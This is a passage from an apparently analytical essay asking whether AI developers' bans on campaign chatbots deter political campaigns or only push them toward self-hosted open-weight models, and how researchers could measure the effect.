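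Defenders can reply that running a model oneself is still too hard for most campaigns. Ergo needs at least four of the newest data-centre GPUs or eight of the previous type, according to KIberblick. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*), which is far too much for a home computer. A school board candidate with little technical help won't try to run either model.

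This difficulty matters less for vendors. A texting firm has to set up a model only once for all its clients, and it can choose a smaller one such as gpt-oss or pay a hosting company to do the technical work. Most campaigns buy their bots from vendors anyway, so the difficulty mainly stops volunteers and candidates who build their own. These may be the least dangerous users and the ones with the least money for alternatives.

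Reputational risk may deter more campaigns than technical difficulty. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that Democratic campaigns were more hesitant than Republican ones to try new technology. Eric Wilson, the Republican strategist, suggested that worries about AI's effect on the environment and unions matter more in Democratic politics. An American candidate might also not want to explain why her chatbot runs on a Chinese model. She could avoid that by choosing Ergo or gpt-oss, but those models are weaker.

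But campaigns that fear their own voters' reaction would avoid candidate chatbots with or without a developer's ban. The ban adds to that fear only when it becomes news, as it did for Dean Phillips. A campaign that runs its own model from the start won't face that publicity, because no company can cut it off.

The other reply doesn't depend on how many campaigns switch. A company is responsible for what it helps to do, even if someone else would have helped instead. A locksmith's refusal to open a stranger's door isn't pointless just because another locksmith will open it. This is a good answer to the claim that a developer must serve campaigns because they can get a model elsewhere. But the locksmith is right to refuse because the stranger may not live there. A candidate who has authorised a labelled bot is more like a customer who has shown proof of address, so the developer still has to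 explain what is wrong with providing the bot.

OpenAI also can't easily use this reply while it gives gpt-oss to everyone, including campaigns. It could argue that hosting a bot means taking part in every conversation, while releasing a general-purpose model is more like selling paper to a printer. That difference is real, but relying on it makes the ban a rule about OpenAI's own involvement and gives voters who talk to the bot no more protection.

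### How to tell the two apart

The known cases are too few to settle whether bans deter campaigns. Most of the bots that OpenAI is known to have acted against kept running or soon returned, but reporters tend to follow bots that come back, and a campaign that read OpenAI's policy and dropped the idea would have gone unreported. It is also unclear whether the surviving bots moved to unmonitored systems, and VIC stayed on OpenAI's.

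Anthropic's policy change is a better test. If its earlier ban only moved campaigns to other models, bots on Claude should increase while bots on other models decrease. If the ban deterred campaigns from using bots at all, the total should rise. Researchers would need to know which model each bot used before and after the change, and to allow for the general growth in campaign chatbots. Vendors might tell them this in confidence, even if they won't tell reporters.

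OpenAI could also check whether each campaign bot is back online a month after its account was closed, and publish the totals without naming anyone. This would still miss campaigns that never applied for an account, so a survey would have to ask campaign managers whether they had considered a chatbot and why they decided against it. If managers mention a developer's rules, that is evidence that the bans deter campaigns, but those who mention cost or bad publicity would probably have made the same decision without a ban.

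Neither count would show whether the bots that moved did more harm. To estimate *k*, researchers could ask bots on hosted and self-run models the same few hundred voter questions and compare their shares of false answers. Testing bots that text only selected voters would require the campaigns' cooperation, and the campaigns with the worst bots are the least likely to agree.
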